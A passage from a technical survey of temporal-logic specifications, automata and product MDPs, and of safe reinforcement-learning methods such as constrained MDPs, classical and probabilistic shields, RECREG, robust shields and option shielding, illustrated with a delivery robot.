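This follows from a classical theorem, recounted by Cimatti and colleagues, that LTL expresses exactly the properties that *counter-free* automata recognise. An automaton has a counter if some finite trace returns it to the state where it began only after two or more repetitions. In the camera's automaton, the one-step trace {a} leads from "even" to "odd", and a second {a} leads back to "even". Every deterministic automaton for this requirement contains such a cycle, because it must distinguish an even number of past steps from an odd number. A designer who wants to stay within LTL can move the counter into the environment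 by adding a proposition "even" to the labels. The requirement then becomes G (¬even ∨ a).

A safety property is *regular* if a finite automaton recognises its bad prefixes. All LTL safety properties are regular, but as the camera example shows, some regular safety properties cannot be written in LTL. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this point to argue for stating safety constraints as automata. Other safety properties are not regular. The course notes *Semantics & Verification* (Riba, 2025) give the example of a vending machine that must never serve more drinks than it has received payments. A bad prefix is one in which drinks outnumber payments. To recognise it, an automaton would have to keep track of the surplus of payments, which a finite automaton cannot do because the surplus can grow without limit.

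The corresponding term for infinite traces is *omega-regular*, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise the property with one of the acceptance conditions described below.

### Finite traces

For episodic tasks, designers often use LTLf, which interprets LTL formulas over finite traces. The last step of a trace has no next step, so X φ is false there for every φ. The weak next formula N φ is true at the last step and equivalent to X φ at every other step, so "N false" holds only at the last step.

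Some familiar formulas change meaning on finite traces. G F a requires a to occur at or after every step, including the last, so a must hold at the last step, and that occurrence also satisfies the requirement for every earlier step. F G a requires a to hold from some step to the end, which is possible exactly when a holds at the last step. Both formulas therefore mean "a holds at the last step", so if a designer writes G F dock for an episodic task, the robot only needs to dock once, at the end.

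The syntactic fragments also stop separating safety from co-safety over finite traces. Cimatti and colleagues show that each fragment can then express everything in LTLf once it includes the weak next. For example, G φ is equivalent to φ U (φ ∧ N false), an "until" formula whose right-hand side can hold only at the last step.

In exchange, a DFA is enough for every LTLf formula. The DFA accepts exactly the finite traces that satisfy the formula, so the goal is always to finish the episode in an accepting state. If the agent decides when to finish, this is a reachability goal. It matches co-safety over infinite traces, because the LTL-definable co-safety properties are exactly those of the form "some prefix satisfies a given LTLf formula".

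This reading makes safety requirements very easy to meet. A robot that may stop at any time satisfies G ¬spill by stopping after one clean step. If the environment ends the episode, the robot has to be in an accepting state at that moment, and the program must mark the end explicitly. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026), which trains sequence models on recorded trajectories, appends an end-of-trace symbol and counts any trace without one as not satisfying the formula. The paper also uses "liveness" loosely, to mean reaching the goal before the episode ends.

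### From finite traces back to infinite ones

Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, recover the lost classes by using LTLf formulas as the prefix tests of Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy. For an LTLf formula φ, the LTLf+ formula ∀φ expresses safety (every prefix satisfies φ), ∃φ co-safety (some prefix does), ∀∃φ recurrence (infinitely many do) and ∃∀φ persistence (all but finitely many do). LTLf+ also allows combining these formulas with "and", "or" and "not", and has exactly the expressive power of LTL. The requirement ∃(F goal ∧ G ¬spill) means that the robot delivers and has not spilled up to and including that step. Unlike (¬spill) U goal, it rules out a spill during the delivery. The same LTLf formula can express recurrence or persistence, depending on the quantifier. Since G F dock means "docked at the last step" on each prefix, ∀∃(G F dock) requires infinitely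 many visits to the dock, while ∃∀(G F dock) requires the robot to stay there from some point on.

All four automata are built from the DFA for φ. For ∃φ, every accepting state becomes a trap, so a trace that reaches one stays accepted. For ∀φ, every rejecting state becomes a trap. For ∀∃φ and ∃∀φ, the states and transitions stay the same. A trace satisfies ∀∃φ if it visits accepting states infinitely often, and ∃∀φ if it visits rejecting states only finitely often.

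### Automata for infinite traces

A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if some run on that trace takes accepting transitions infinitely often. A single state is enough for G F dock, with an accepting self-loop for label sets that contain dock and a non-accepting self-loop for the rest. Many authors mark states as accepting instead of transitions, and the automaton then needs two states, "home" and "away".

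Deterministic Büchi automata recognise the omega-regular recurrence properties and no others. They cannot recognise F G dock, as a short argument by contradiction shows.

1. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton recognises F G dock. It accepts the trace on which the robot is always docked, so it takes an accepting transition after some number n₁ of docked steps.
2. Let the robot leave for one step at that point and then dock forever. This trace also satisfies F G dock, so the automaton takes another accepting transition after some further number n₂ of docked steps.
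3. Let the robot leave again, and repeat without end. Because the automaton is deterministic, its run on the resulting trace passes through all these accepting transitions, so it accepts the trace.
4. But on this trace the robot leaves the dock infinitely often, which violates F G dock.

The argument fails for a nondeterministic automaton. In such an automaton, a state may have several successors for the same label set, so the accepting runs on the different traces in steps 1 and 2 need not begin with the same sequence of states.

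One remedy is to change the acceptance condition. A co-Büchi automaton accepts if the run takes rejecting transitions only finitely often. The one-state automaton for G F dock therefore recognises F G dock if its "not docked" transition is made rejecting. A Rabin automaton combines the Büchi and co-Büchi conditions. It has a list of pairs (B₁, G₁), …, (Bₖ, Gₖ) of sets of states, and it accepts if, for at least one pair, the run visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often. The single pair ({away}, {home}) works for F G dock. Deterministic Rabin automata recognise exactly the omega-regular properties, as *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) notes, so every LTL formula can be translated into one.

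Another remedy is to keep the simple Büchi condition and allow some nondeterminism. A *limit-deterministic* Büchi automaton is deterministic once a run reaches its accepting part. For F G dock, the automaton starts in a state "searching", where the run can stay whatever the labels are. At any step the run may jump to "committed", where docked steps take accepting transitions and any other step leads to a trap. A trace satisfies F G dock exactly when the run can jump at some step and never enter the trap.

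In an uncertain environment, the policy must make that jump as an extra action without knowing the future, which can lower the probability of an accepting run. For example, an automaton may start with a choice between two branches, one that continues only if the next label set contains goal and one that continues only if it does not. The branch that continues then accepts everything. Every infinite trace has an accepting run, so every policy satisfies the property with probability 1. But if the next label set contains goal with probability 0.5, a policy that must choose the branch in advance gets an accepting run with probability only 0.5. This automaton is limit-deterministic, so limit-determinism alone does not prevent the problem.

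An automaton is *good for MDPs* if this loss never occurs, meaning that in every finite MDP the highest probability of producing an accepting run equals the highest probability of satisfying the property. De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, take the definition from Hahn and colleagues (2020). Deterministic automata qualify trivially, and so do limit-deterministic automata from suitable constructions. The automaton for F G dock qualifies because a policy can wait to jump until the robot is at a dock where it can stay. Testing whether an arbitrary Büchi automaton is good for MDPs is PSPACE-hard, so De Giacomo and colleagues give a construction from LTLf+ formulas whose output is always good for MDPs.

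### How large the automata become

A short formula can require a very large automaton. The formula F (dock ∧ X²⁰ goal), where X²⁰ stands for twenty copies of X, means that at some time the robot is docked and exactly 20 steps later it delivers. Until this happens, a DFA has to record at which of the last 20 steps the robot was docked, since a delivery exactly 20 steps after any of them would satisfy the formula. This takes 2²⁰ states, plus one for success, for a total of 1,048,577. For a nondeterministic automaton, 22 states are enough, because it can guess which visit to the dock will lead to success and count 20 steps from there.

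The worst cases are as follows, where n is the length of the formula.

| Formula | Automaton | Worst-case number of states |
|---|---|---|
| LTLf | nondeterministic finite | exponential in n |
| LTLf | deterministic finite | doubly exponential in n |
| Past operators only, finite traces | deterministic finite | exponential in n |
| LTL | nondeterministic Büchi | exponential in n |
| LTL | deterministic Rabin, or limit-deterministic Büchi | doubly exponential in n |

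The DFAs for the prefixes of LTL safety and co-safety formulas can also reach doubly exponential size. Formulas with past operators, which Aminof and colleagues use in a version of their logic called PPLTL+, avoid some of this growth only when the requirement is short to state in the past tense, such as "the robot delivers, having docked exactly 20 steps earlier". Rewriting an LTLf formula in the past tense can make it exponentially longer. The three-state and five-state examples suggest that typical robot tasks are far from the worst case.

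### The product MDP

Running the environment and the automaton side by side gives the product MDP. For a deterministic automaton, building the product MDP takes four steps.

1. A state of the product is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state.
2. The initial state is (s₀, δ(q₀, L(s₀))), since the automaton reads the label of the starting position first.
3. The actions are those of the environment.
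4. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise.

Kwon and colleagues, Goodall and Belardinelli, and Riba all use this convention. De Giacomo and colleagues instead have the automaton read the label of the state the agent leaves, so the automaton lags one step behind. Both conventions give the same satisfaction probabilities, but a program that mixes them reads a label twice or skips one. If the automaton is nondeterministic, the policy chooses the successor q′ along with the action.

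Suppose the robot starts in a hall. The action "fast" has a 0.9 probability of taking it to the desk, where it delivers, and a 0.1 probability of taking it to a doorstep, where it spills. The action "slow" takes it to the desk with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it in the hall. From the doorstep it always goes on to the desk, where it stays. The requirement is (¬spill) U goal, with the three-state automaton from above. The robot can reach four of the nine pairs of location and automaton state: (hall, waiting), (desk, done), (doorstep, failed) and (desk, failed).

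In the environment alone, the robot reaches the desk with probability 1 whichever action it uses. The product splits the desk into two states according to what happened on the way. The robot reaches (desk, done) with probability 0.9 using "fast" and with probability 1 by repeating "slow", so "slow" is optimal.

The automaton state also stores what a policy may need to remember, such as whether a robot in the corridor has already delivered its parcel. As Kwon and colleagues put it, a memoryless policy in the product is a finite-memory policy in the environment.

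A learner does not need to know P or construct the product in advance. After each action the environment returns s′, and the program computes q′ from L(s′) with one look-up. However, the learner has a larger space to explore. An environment with 1,000 states and the million-state automaton above could give about a billion pairs, although the robot may be able to reach only a fraction of them. Kazemi and colleagues also point out that, even if the agent can get from every state of the environment to every other, it may not be able to do so in the product. For example, no path leads from "failed" back to "waiting", even though the robot can walk back from the desk to the hall.

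### What each class becomes in the product

A safety property becomes a set to avoid. If U is the set of pairs whose automaton state accepts bad prefixes, then

Pr(π ⊨ φ) = 1 − Pr(π reaches U),

an identity on which Goodall and Belardinelli base their method. However complicated the original formula was, the requirement on the product has the simple form G ¬unsafe. A co-safety property becomes a set to reach, namely the pairs whose automaton state accepts good prefixes, and its satisfaction probability is the probability of getting there.

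Recurrence, persistence and their combinations depend on where a run can remain, rather than on any single visit. An *end component* is a set of product states, with at least one permitted action for each, such that no permitted action can lead out of the set and the permitted actions connect every state in the set to every other. End components are useful because of two facts that go back to work by de Alfaro in the 1990s. First, inside any end component, some policy stays forever and, with probability 1, takes every permitted action infinitely often. Second, under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component with probability 1.

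An end component is *accepting* if a run that visits all of it infinitely often satisfies the automaton's condition. For a Büchi automaton, this means the component contains an accepting transition. For a Rabin automaton, it means that for some pair (Gᵢ, Bᵢ) the component contains a state of Gᵢ and none of Bᵢ. The highest probability of satisfying the requirement equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component.

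| Lowest class | Deterministic automaton | Goal in the product |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | DFA for bad prefixes | avoid its accepting states |
| Co-safety | DFA for good prefixes | reach its accepting states |
| Obligation, recurrence | Büchi | reach an accepting end component and keep taking accepting transitions |
| Persistence | co-Büchi | reach an end component free of rejecting transitions and stay there |
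| Reactivity | Rabin | reach an end component that satisfies some pair and visit all of it forever |

Suppose the robot must satisfy G F dock and starts in a lobby. The lift takes it to the east wing with probability 0.8, and the stairs take it there with probability 0.6. Otherwise, it ends up in the west wing. It can move freely within a wing but never leave it, and only the east wing has a dock. Each wing is an end component, but only the east wing is accepting, so the best satisfaction probability is 0.8, which the robot achieves by taking the lift.

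*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. The automaton records whether the car has made no visits, one visit, or more than one. The product has five end components: staying at home before any visit, staying at home after one visit, and three ways of continuing after a second visit. Only staying at home after one visit is accepting. Before any visit, the car can be in the same place doing the same thing, but the automaton is in a different state.

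Reaching an accepting end component does not guarantee that the requirement is satisfied. A robot in the east wing can pace the corridor forever and never dock, because the corridor is a smaller end component inside the accepting one. A reward for being in the wing would not distinguish this robot from one that docks every night.

Whether a set of pairs is an end component also depends on which transitions in the environment have positive probability. For safety and co-safety, the automaton state alone determines whether a pair is unsafe or a success, so the program can identify these pairs from the start. If every action in the east wing carries a 0.0001 chance that the robot falls down a shaft with no way out, the wing is no longer an end component, and the best probability of satisfying G F dock drops from 0.8 to 0. Until a fall occurs, the learner has no data that distinguishes this building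 from one without the shaft.

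## Enforcing a safety property during and after training

In the product MDP, satisfying a safety property means staying out of the unsafe pairs of environment state and automaton state. A designer can make violations part of the objective, as a penalty or a constraint, and rely on training to find a policy that avoids them. Alternatively, the designer can place a mechanism between the learner and the robot that checks each action and replaces the ones that are too risky. The two approaches differ most in what they guarantee during training, when a real robot can already spill.

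### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP has a cost cₜ at each step as well as a reward. The task is to

maximise E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ] subject to E[ c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ] ≤ d,

where the designer chooses the limit d. For a small MDP with known transition probabilities, linear programming solves this problem. In larger ones, a common method uses a Lagrange multiplier λ. The learner maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, and the program raises λ while the measured cost exceeds d and lowers it otherwise. This spares the designer from guessing a penalty by hand.

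"The robot spills in at most 5 per cent of runs" is a different constraint, Pr(π violates G ¬spill) ≤ 0.05, and the expected cost does not determine this probability. Suppose each spill has a cost of 1. One robot spills once in every fifth run. Another spills 20 times in one run out of 100 and never in the others. Both average 0.2 spills per run, but the first violates the formula with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.01. With discounting, the expected cost can be small even if every run violates the formula. For γ = 0.95, a robot that spills only at step 100 of every run has an expected cost of 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, far below a limit of 0.05.

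A better choice of cost removes both problems. If the robot incurs a cost of 1 only when it first enters an unsafe pair, without discounting, its expected cost equals its probability of violation. The remaining weakness is that the multiplier rises only after the robot has spilled too often, and the final policy satisfies the constraint only if training converges to a solution. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) say that Lagrangian methods often work well in practice but cannot guarantee safety at any given time. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their own method with seven others, three of them based on constrained MDPs, on small benchmark tasks. The other seven varied more in safety, and those that met the limit often earned less reward.

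### Shields from a safety game

A shield is a mechanism that checks and replaces actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) traces the classical version to a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues. The classical construction starts with a safety abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what matters for the safety property. The abstraction records which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The construction then uses a game against the environment in which the robot picks an action, the environment picks any possible outcome, and the robot loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state.

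1. Discard all unsafe states.
2. Discard every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome among the discarded states.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all remain.

Suppose the delivery robot rolls along a corridor that ends at a stairwell. Its state is the number of free cells ahead and its speed, from 0 to 3. At each step it brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, changing its speed by at most 1, and then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. If it moves at all, a wet floor may carry it one cell further. If it moves more cells than are free, it falls and spills its load.

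At speed 2, braking moves the robot one or two cells, so the first round discards states with speed 2 and fewer than two free cells. For the same reason, it discards states with speed 3 and fewer than three free cells. At speed 3 with three or four free cells, braking avoids an immediate fall but can leave the robot at speed 2 with too little room, so the second round discards those states too. The third round removes nothing, so the robot needs at least two free cells at speed 2 and five at speed 3. At speed 2 with six free cells, the shield allows braking and holding but blocks acceleration, which would leave the robot at speed 3 with only two or three free cells.

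Heck and colleagues restate that this shield makes every agent safe and never interferes with an agent that already avoids all risk. Both guarantees hold for any learning algorithm, from the first step of training, provided the robot starts in a remaining state and the abstraction includes every transition that can occur.

A shield can be connected to a learner in two ways, both offered by TempestPy, the software library in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026). A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, so the learning algorithm must accept such a list. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice, which works with any algorithm but can bias what the agent learns from the corrected steps.

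The worst-case view suits environments with a real opponent. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's grid worlds, an agent must reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. With a shield that tolerated no risk, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary. Without a shield, it never learned to avoid capture reliably, and its reward stayed low.

The same view can forbid too much when outcomes depend only on chance. If the wet floor carries the robot too far once in a million moves, the shield still blocks every action that is safe only when this doesn't happen. If every action always carries some risk, step 2 eventually discards every state and no shield exists. In a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, Heck and colleagues found that the classical shield allowed only 2 per cent of the choices of an agent trained purely for reward.

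### Shields from the least achievable risk

Probabilistic shields accept some risk. They need the transition probabilities as well as the possible transitions. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s that any policy can achieve, with V(s) = 1 if s is itself unsafe. The risk of an action is then

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

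This is the risk of taking the action once and behaving as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose crossing a ramp makes the robot spill with probability 0.02 and otherwise leads to a place where it can stay safe. The risk is 0.02 · 1 + 0.98 · 0 = 0.02. A side door never causes an immediate spill, but half the time it leads to a yard where the lowest achievable risk is 0.08, and otherwise it leads to a place where the robot can stay safe. Taking the door has a risk of 0.5 · 0.08 = 0.04, so the door is more dangerous than the ramp.

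The simplest probabilistic shield allows an action if its risk does not exceed a threshold δ. When no action in a state meets the threshold, TempestPy allows only the least risky ones. Pranger and Könighofer tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on a cliff walk in which the agent slips sideways with probability 0.1 and can land in lava. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

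Pranger and Könighofer write that such a shield provably enforces the threshold. This is true of each allowed action individually, but not of the whole run. If the limit is 5 per cent and each crossing of the ramp has a 2 per cent risk of a spill, the shield allows every crossing. A robot that crosses 50 times spills at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

### Risk budgets for a whole run

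To keep the total risk below a limit ε, the shield can use a separate threshold εₜ for each step, with thresholds that sum to at most ε. Over 50 steps with a limit of 5 per cent, an equal split gives 0.001 per step. The probability of a spill after fifty actions with that risk is about 0.049. But the robot can then never cross the ramp, even though a single crossing would be well within the limit.

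Runs without a fixed end need budgets that shrink over time. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²), which sums to exactly ε over infinitely many steps. With ε = 0.05, the first budget is about 0.030 and the second about 0.008. The robot may cross the ramp at step 0 but not later, even if it did not cross at step 0.

They also describe a running budget that depends on what the robot has done. After each step, the program subtracts the action's immediate risk and, since the robot has survived, divides the remainder by the probability of surviving that step. If the budget starts at 0.05, one crossing leaves (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98 ≈ 0.031 and a second leaves about 0.011, so the robot may cross twice, whenever it chooses.

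A single running budget can still allow too much risk when an action can lead to places with different risks. The side door is allowed because its total risk is only 0.04, and the budget stays at 0.05 because the action causes no immediate spill. Half the time the robot enters the yard, where it spills with probability 0.08 whatever it does. Otherwise it enters a safe hall, where it may take an action with a risk of 0.049. The overall probability of a spill is 0.5 · 0.08 + 0.5 · 0.049 ≈ 0.065, which exceeds the budget. Avoiding this requires separate budgets for the yard and the hall, which the robust shields described below provide.

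### RECREG

Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, combines step budgets with learning. It trains a task policy and a backup policy on the product MDP. The task policy maximises reward. The backup policy minimises the probability of ever reaching an unsafe pair, using eventual discounting, which counts late violations as heavily as early ones. At step t, the task policy proposes an action, and the program estimates the risk of taking it and following the backup policy from then on. If the risk is below εₜ, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

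An earlier method, Recovery RL, also has a backup policy, but it estimates risk under the task and backup policies combined. It can therefore reject an action because the half-trained task policy would make mistakes afterwards, even if the backup policy could have prevented them. RECREG's test depends only on the backup policy, so the shield allows more actions as that policy improves.

RECREG also gives rejected proposals a value of 0 when training the task policy. This discourages them only because the method assumes that rewards are never negative. If each step carried a small penalty, an allowed action could have a negative value, lower than that of a rejected one.

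The central theorem is that if the backup policy's initial risk is below ε and the step budgets sum to at most ε, the shielded robot violates the safety property with probability at most ε, whatever the task policy proposes. This is slightly too strong, because the proof leaves out the risk that the robot runs while the backup policy is in control. Suppose ε = 0.05 and there are two steps, each with a budget of 0.025. At the first step, every action spills with probability 0.04, so the task policy's proposal fails the test and the backup policy takes that unavoidable risk. At the second step, the robot could act without risk, but the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.02, which passes. The total probability of a spill is 1 − 0.96 · 0.98 ≈ 0.059, which is above ε.

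The bound holds if the backup policy has no risk at the start. If it has some, the designer can subtract that risk from ε before dividing up the rest. In the example, this leaves 0.01 for both steps together, and the shield blocks the second action.

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the program estimates risk.

In the exact mode, the designer supplies the transition probabilities, and the program computes the safest policy and all risks before training. The agent still has to learn the rewards, but the shield works from the first step.

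In the model-based mode, the program estimates the probabilities by counting transitions. It looks only H steps ahead, on the assumption that any action whose eventual risk reaches the threshold already reaches it within H steps. A car that is too close to stop, for instance, will hit the obstacle within a bounded time. The program also leaves a margin ε′ for estimation errors, and a second theorem gives the number of visits to each state–action pair that makes this margin large enough with confidence 1 − δ. Up to a constant, it is

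(H / ε′)² · |S| · log(|S||A| / δ).

The margin must be smaller than the step budget. With 100 states, H = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, the first two factors alone give ten billion visits per pair. At one visit a second, one pair would take more than 300 years. This is a worst-case figure, but it means the theorem offers no practical protection to a physical robot that starts learning with no prior knowledge.

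In the model-free mode, the program keeps a table of the risk within H steps for each state and action, which it updates after every transition without estimating probabilities. This mode's guarantee is only asymptotic. A third theorem states that, in all three modes, the task policy's values converge to those of the best policy that respects the step budgets. That policy may earn less than the best policy that respects only the overall limit ε, as the ban on crossing the ramp showed.

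On small benchmarks, the model-based and model-free modes met the required safety probability in almost all environments over the last 100 training episodes. The exceptions mostly had many states. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with ProbShield, a 2025 method that divides the budget among the possible next states.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
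|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

RECREG had higher returns in all four. Each method fell short of the required safety once, by no more than the margin of error. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower returns to its larger action space, since the agent must choose budgets along with its actions.

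For environments too large for tabular methods, RECREG is combined with DreamerV3, which learns a neural simulator of the environment and tries out actions in it. In the Atari game Seaquest, one requirement was to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Tracking this requirement takes an automaton with 31 states. The agent scored higher than the other methods tested and had a low violation rate. Its protection depends on the accuracy of the learned simulator, and no bound on that accuracy is available.

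### Why a shield cannot allow every acceptable policy

The classical shield is both safe and as permissive as possible. Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can guarantee both when the limit is strictly between 0 and 1. In their counterexample, adapted to the delivery robot, the limit is 0.5 and a lift takes the robot to the east or west wing with equal probability. In either wing, the short route always causes a spill and the long route never does.

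A policy that takes the short route in only one wing, east or west, is acceptable, but one that takes it in both spills every time. When the robot is in the east and proposes the short route, the shield has no evidence about what the robot would have done in the west. The shield is unsafe if it allows the short route in both wings, and it interferes with an acceptable policy if it blocks the route in either.

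One response is Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield, which assumes the best about places the robot did not visit. It adds up the extra risk of each choice compared with the safest one, weighted by the probability of reaching that point. The short route in the east adds 0.5 · (1 − 0) = 0.5, which is within the limit. The same calculation applies in the west, so the shield allows the policy that always spills. A pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about unvisited places, is safe but blocks the short route in both wings. In the experiments, it was about as restrictive as the classical shield.

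A third option is to decide in advance which risks to allow, for example the short route in the east only. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. They build towards such a shield step by step, starting from one that allows only the safest actions. At each step, the program takes a choice from a log of the agent's behaviour and computes the highest risk that any agent could reach if the shield allowed that choice. If this risk stays within the limit, the shield allows the choice from then on.

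The order matters because accepting one choice early can rule out a more useful one later. The program can also extend the shield during training, but only between episodes. If it did so during an episode, it would permit the short route whether the robot was sent east or west, and the shield would never block the policy that always spills.

In a power-management task, an agent trained only for reward drained the battery with probability 0.479, against a limit of 0.05. The classical shield removed all risk but allowed only 77 per cent of the agent's choices. A shield with a fixed threshold per action blocked nothing and left the risk unchanged. The shield built during training allowed 84 per cent of choices and kept the risk at 0.047. Fixed thresholds did better in a drone-delivery task with about 87,000 states and a limit of 0.2. They allowed 92 per cent of choices at a risk of 0.139, while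 the shield built during training allowed 73 per cent at a risk of 0.197. But a designer can find out whether a fixed threshold meets the limit only by evaluating the resulting policy.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

Heck and colleagues' shields all require the exact transition probabilities, as do ProbShield and RECREG's exact mode. Estimating these probabilities from samples instead can dangerously understate the risk. If the robot crosses a ramp 20 times without a spill, the estimated risk is 0, but this would happen about 12 per cent of the time even if the true risk were 0.1 per crossing.

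Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimate with an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. This gives a *robust MDP*, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from the intervals, and the shield must keep the agent safe whatever the adversary picks. For all the intervals to be correct at once with 95 per cent confidence, each needs a confidence level well above 95 per cent. In an environment with 1,000 transitions, 20 crossings without a spill give an upper limit of about 0.41 on the probability of a spill, and 1,000 crossings without a spill lower it to about 0.011.

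Their shield divides the risk among the possible next states. The agent has a current budget y, which starts at the overall limit. With each action it also assigns a budget to every possible next state, subject to three rules:

- The budget of an unsafe state is 1.
- The budget of any other state is at least an upper bound on its least achievable risk.
- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the worst transition probabilities in the intervals, is at most y.

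With the side door and a budget of 0.05, the yard needs 0.08, so the hall can get at most 0.02, which keeps the robot within its budget. In the building with two wings, the agent can assign 1 to the east and 0 to the west, or the reverse. It commits to this before the lift arrives, so the shield does not have to assume anything about the other wing. This commitment lets Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows the rules is safe and that, if the risk bounds are exact, the shield allows every safe policy. The result does not contradict Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which covers shields that respond only to past behaviour and the current choice, without such a commitment.

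If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the safety guarantee also holds in the real environment. Another theorem bounds the loss of reward and shows that it shrinks as the intervals narrow.

The experiments drew between 10 and 20,000 simulator samples for each state–action pair. The robust shields met the required safety in all three environments. A shield based on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold with small and moderate samples. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. In the other environments, the robust shields earned low rewards when samples were small. Each safety measurement came from only 15 episodes per run, too few to detect small violations, so the case for the robust shields rests mainly on the theorems.

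Samples cannot prove that a transition is impossible, as in the example of the shaft in the east wing. The designer must therefore know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for those that can. If the assumed minimum is 0.001, the guarantee does not cover that shaft, where the chance of a fall was 0.0001. The model can also omit something relevant to safety, such as the weight of the load, and more samples from a simulator that also omits it will not correct this. Pranger and Könighofer regard building the model as the main remaining obstacle to shielding. They generate the model for their own grid worlds automatically from the program that defines the environment, which keeps the model consistent with the program.

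### Shielding whole manoeuvres

Some systems choose among *options*, which are ready-made behaviours such as "drive to the next junction", instead of choosing each small movement separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a whole option will finish safely. Hand-written rules give the probability that a single step is safe, for example by marking a move into a cell with a pedestrian as unsafe. The safety of an option is the expected product of these probabilities over its steps. An option with 50 steps that are each 98 per cent safe has a safety of only about 0.36, so the system can account for accumulated risk that a step-by-step check would miss when it chooses an option.

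Computing this product directly would require knowing the transition probabilities. Ascari and colleagues instead learn the product from experience, using the fact that an option's safety equals the safety of its first step times the safety of the remaining steps. They prove that if every option ends within N steps, applying this equation N times to any starting guess gives the correct value. The proof applies to exact calculation, and their neural estimate has no error bound.

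The method also makes riskier options less likely rather than blocking them. It multiplies the probability of choosing each option by the option's safety and rescales the results. Suppose the agent has two options, one with a safety of 0.5 and one that is completely safe, and chooses the risky one 90 per cent of the time. After the adjustment it still chooses the risky option 82 per cent of the time (0.45 / 0.55), and the probability of a safe outcome rises only from 0.55 to 0.59. Low risk therefore depends on the agent also learning to prefer safe options.

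In a simulated town, a car had to reach its goal without hitting pedestrians, who appeared on the shortest route during school hours. On a small map, the car repeated its previous movement with probability 0.3 regardless of the action it chose, so it could not always stop in time. Option shielding led to 80 per cent fewer violations on this map than a Lagrangian method with the same options, and 75 per cent fewer than shielding single steps. When the safety estimates came from data collected in a separate phase before training, the reductions were 99 and 98 per cent.

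Another objection to shields is that a safe agent may do nothing useful, as the results on a large map illustrate. The rules count "stop" as safe in every situation. The agents that chose single steps had few violations on this map, but none learned to reach the goal, with or without a shield. They would look successful if judged by violations alone, so a designer should report task success next to the violation count.

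### When protection begins

| Method | Needed in advance | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained MDP with a multiplier | a cost for violations | no guarantee | expected cost within the limit, if training converges |
| Classical shield | all possible transitions | no violations from the first step | same |
| Fixed threshold per action | transition probabilities | limits each action from the first step, but not the total | same |
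| RECREG, exact | transition probabilities | total risk within the limit from the first step, after the correction above | same |
| RECREG, model-based | a horizon H | guarantee with stated confidence after enough visits to every pair | same |
| RECREG, model-free | a horizon H | no guarantee | total risk within the limit once the estimates converge, after the same correction |
| Shield built from logs or during training | transition probabilities | total risk within the limit from the first episode | same |
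| Robust shield | samples of every state–action pair | total risk within the limit from the first step, with stated confidence | same |
| Option shielding | options and safety rules | fewer violations in tests, no guarantee | same |

The methods that protect the agent from the first step all rely on knowledge gathered earlier. For the robust shield, this includes samples of the dangerous actions. To establish that a ramp causes a spill 2 per cent of the time, something has to cross it often enough to spill. RECREG's model-based and model-free modes gather this information during training, but their convergence theorem assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and a working shield prevents this for risky actions.

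Training in a simulator resolves the conflict, because spills there do no harm. The guarantee then applies to the simulated building, and it extends to the real building only to the extent that the safety-relevant transition probabilities match in both.

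## Learning to satisfy a co-safety property

In the product MDP, a run satisfies a co-safety property when it reaches a pair whose automaton state accepts good prefixes. A designer can turn this directly into a reward:

1. Run the good-prefix automaton alongside the environment.
2. Pay a reward of 1 when the automaton first enters an accepting state, and 0 at every other step.
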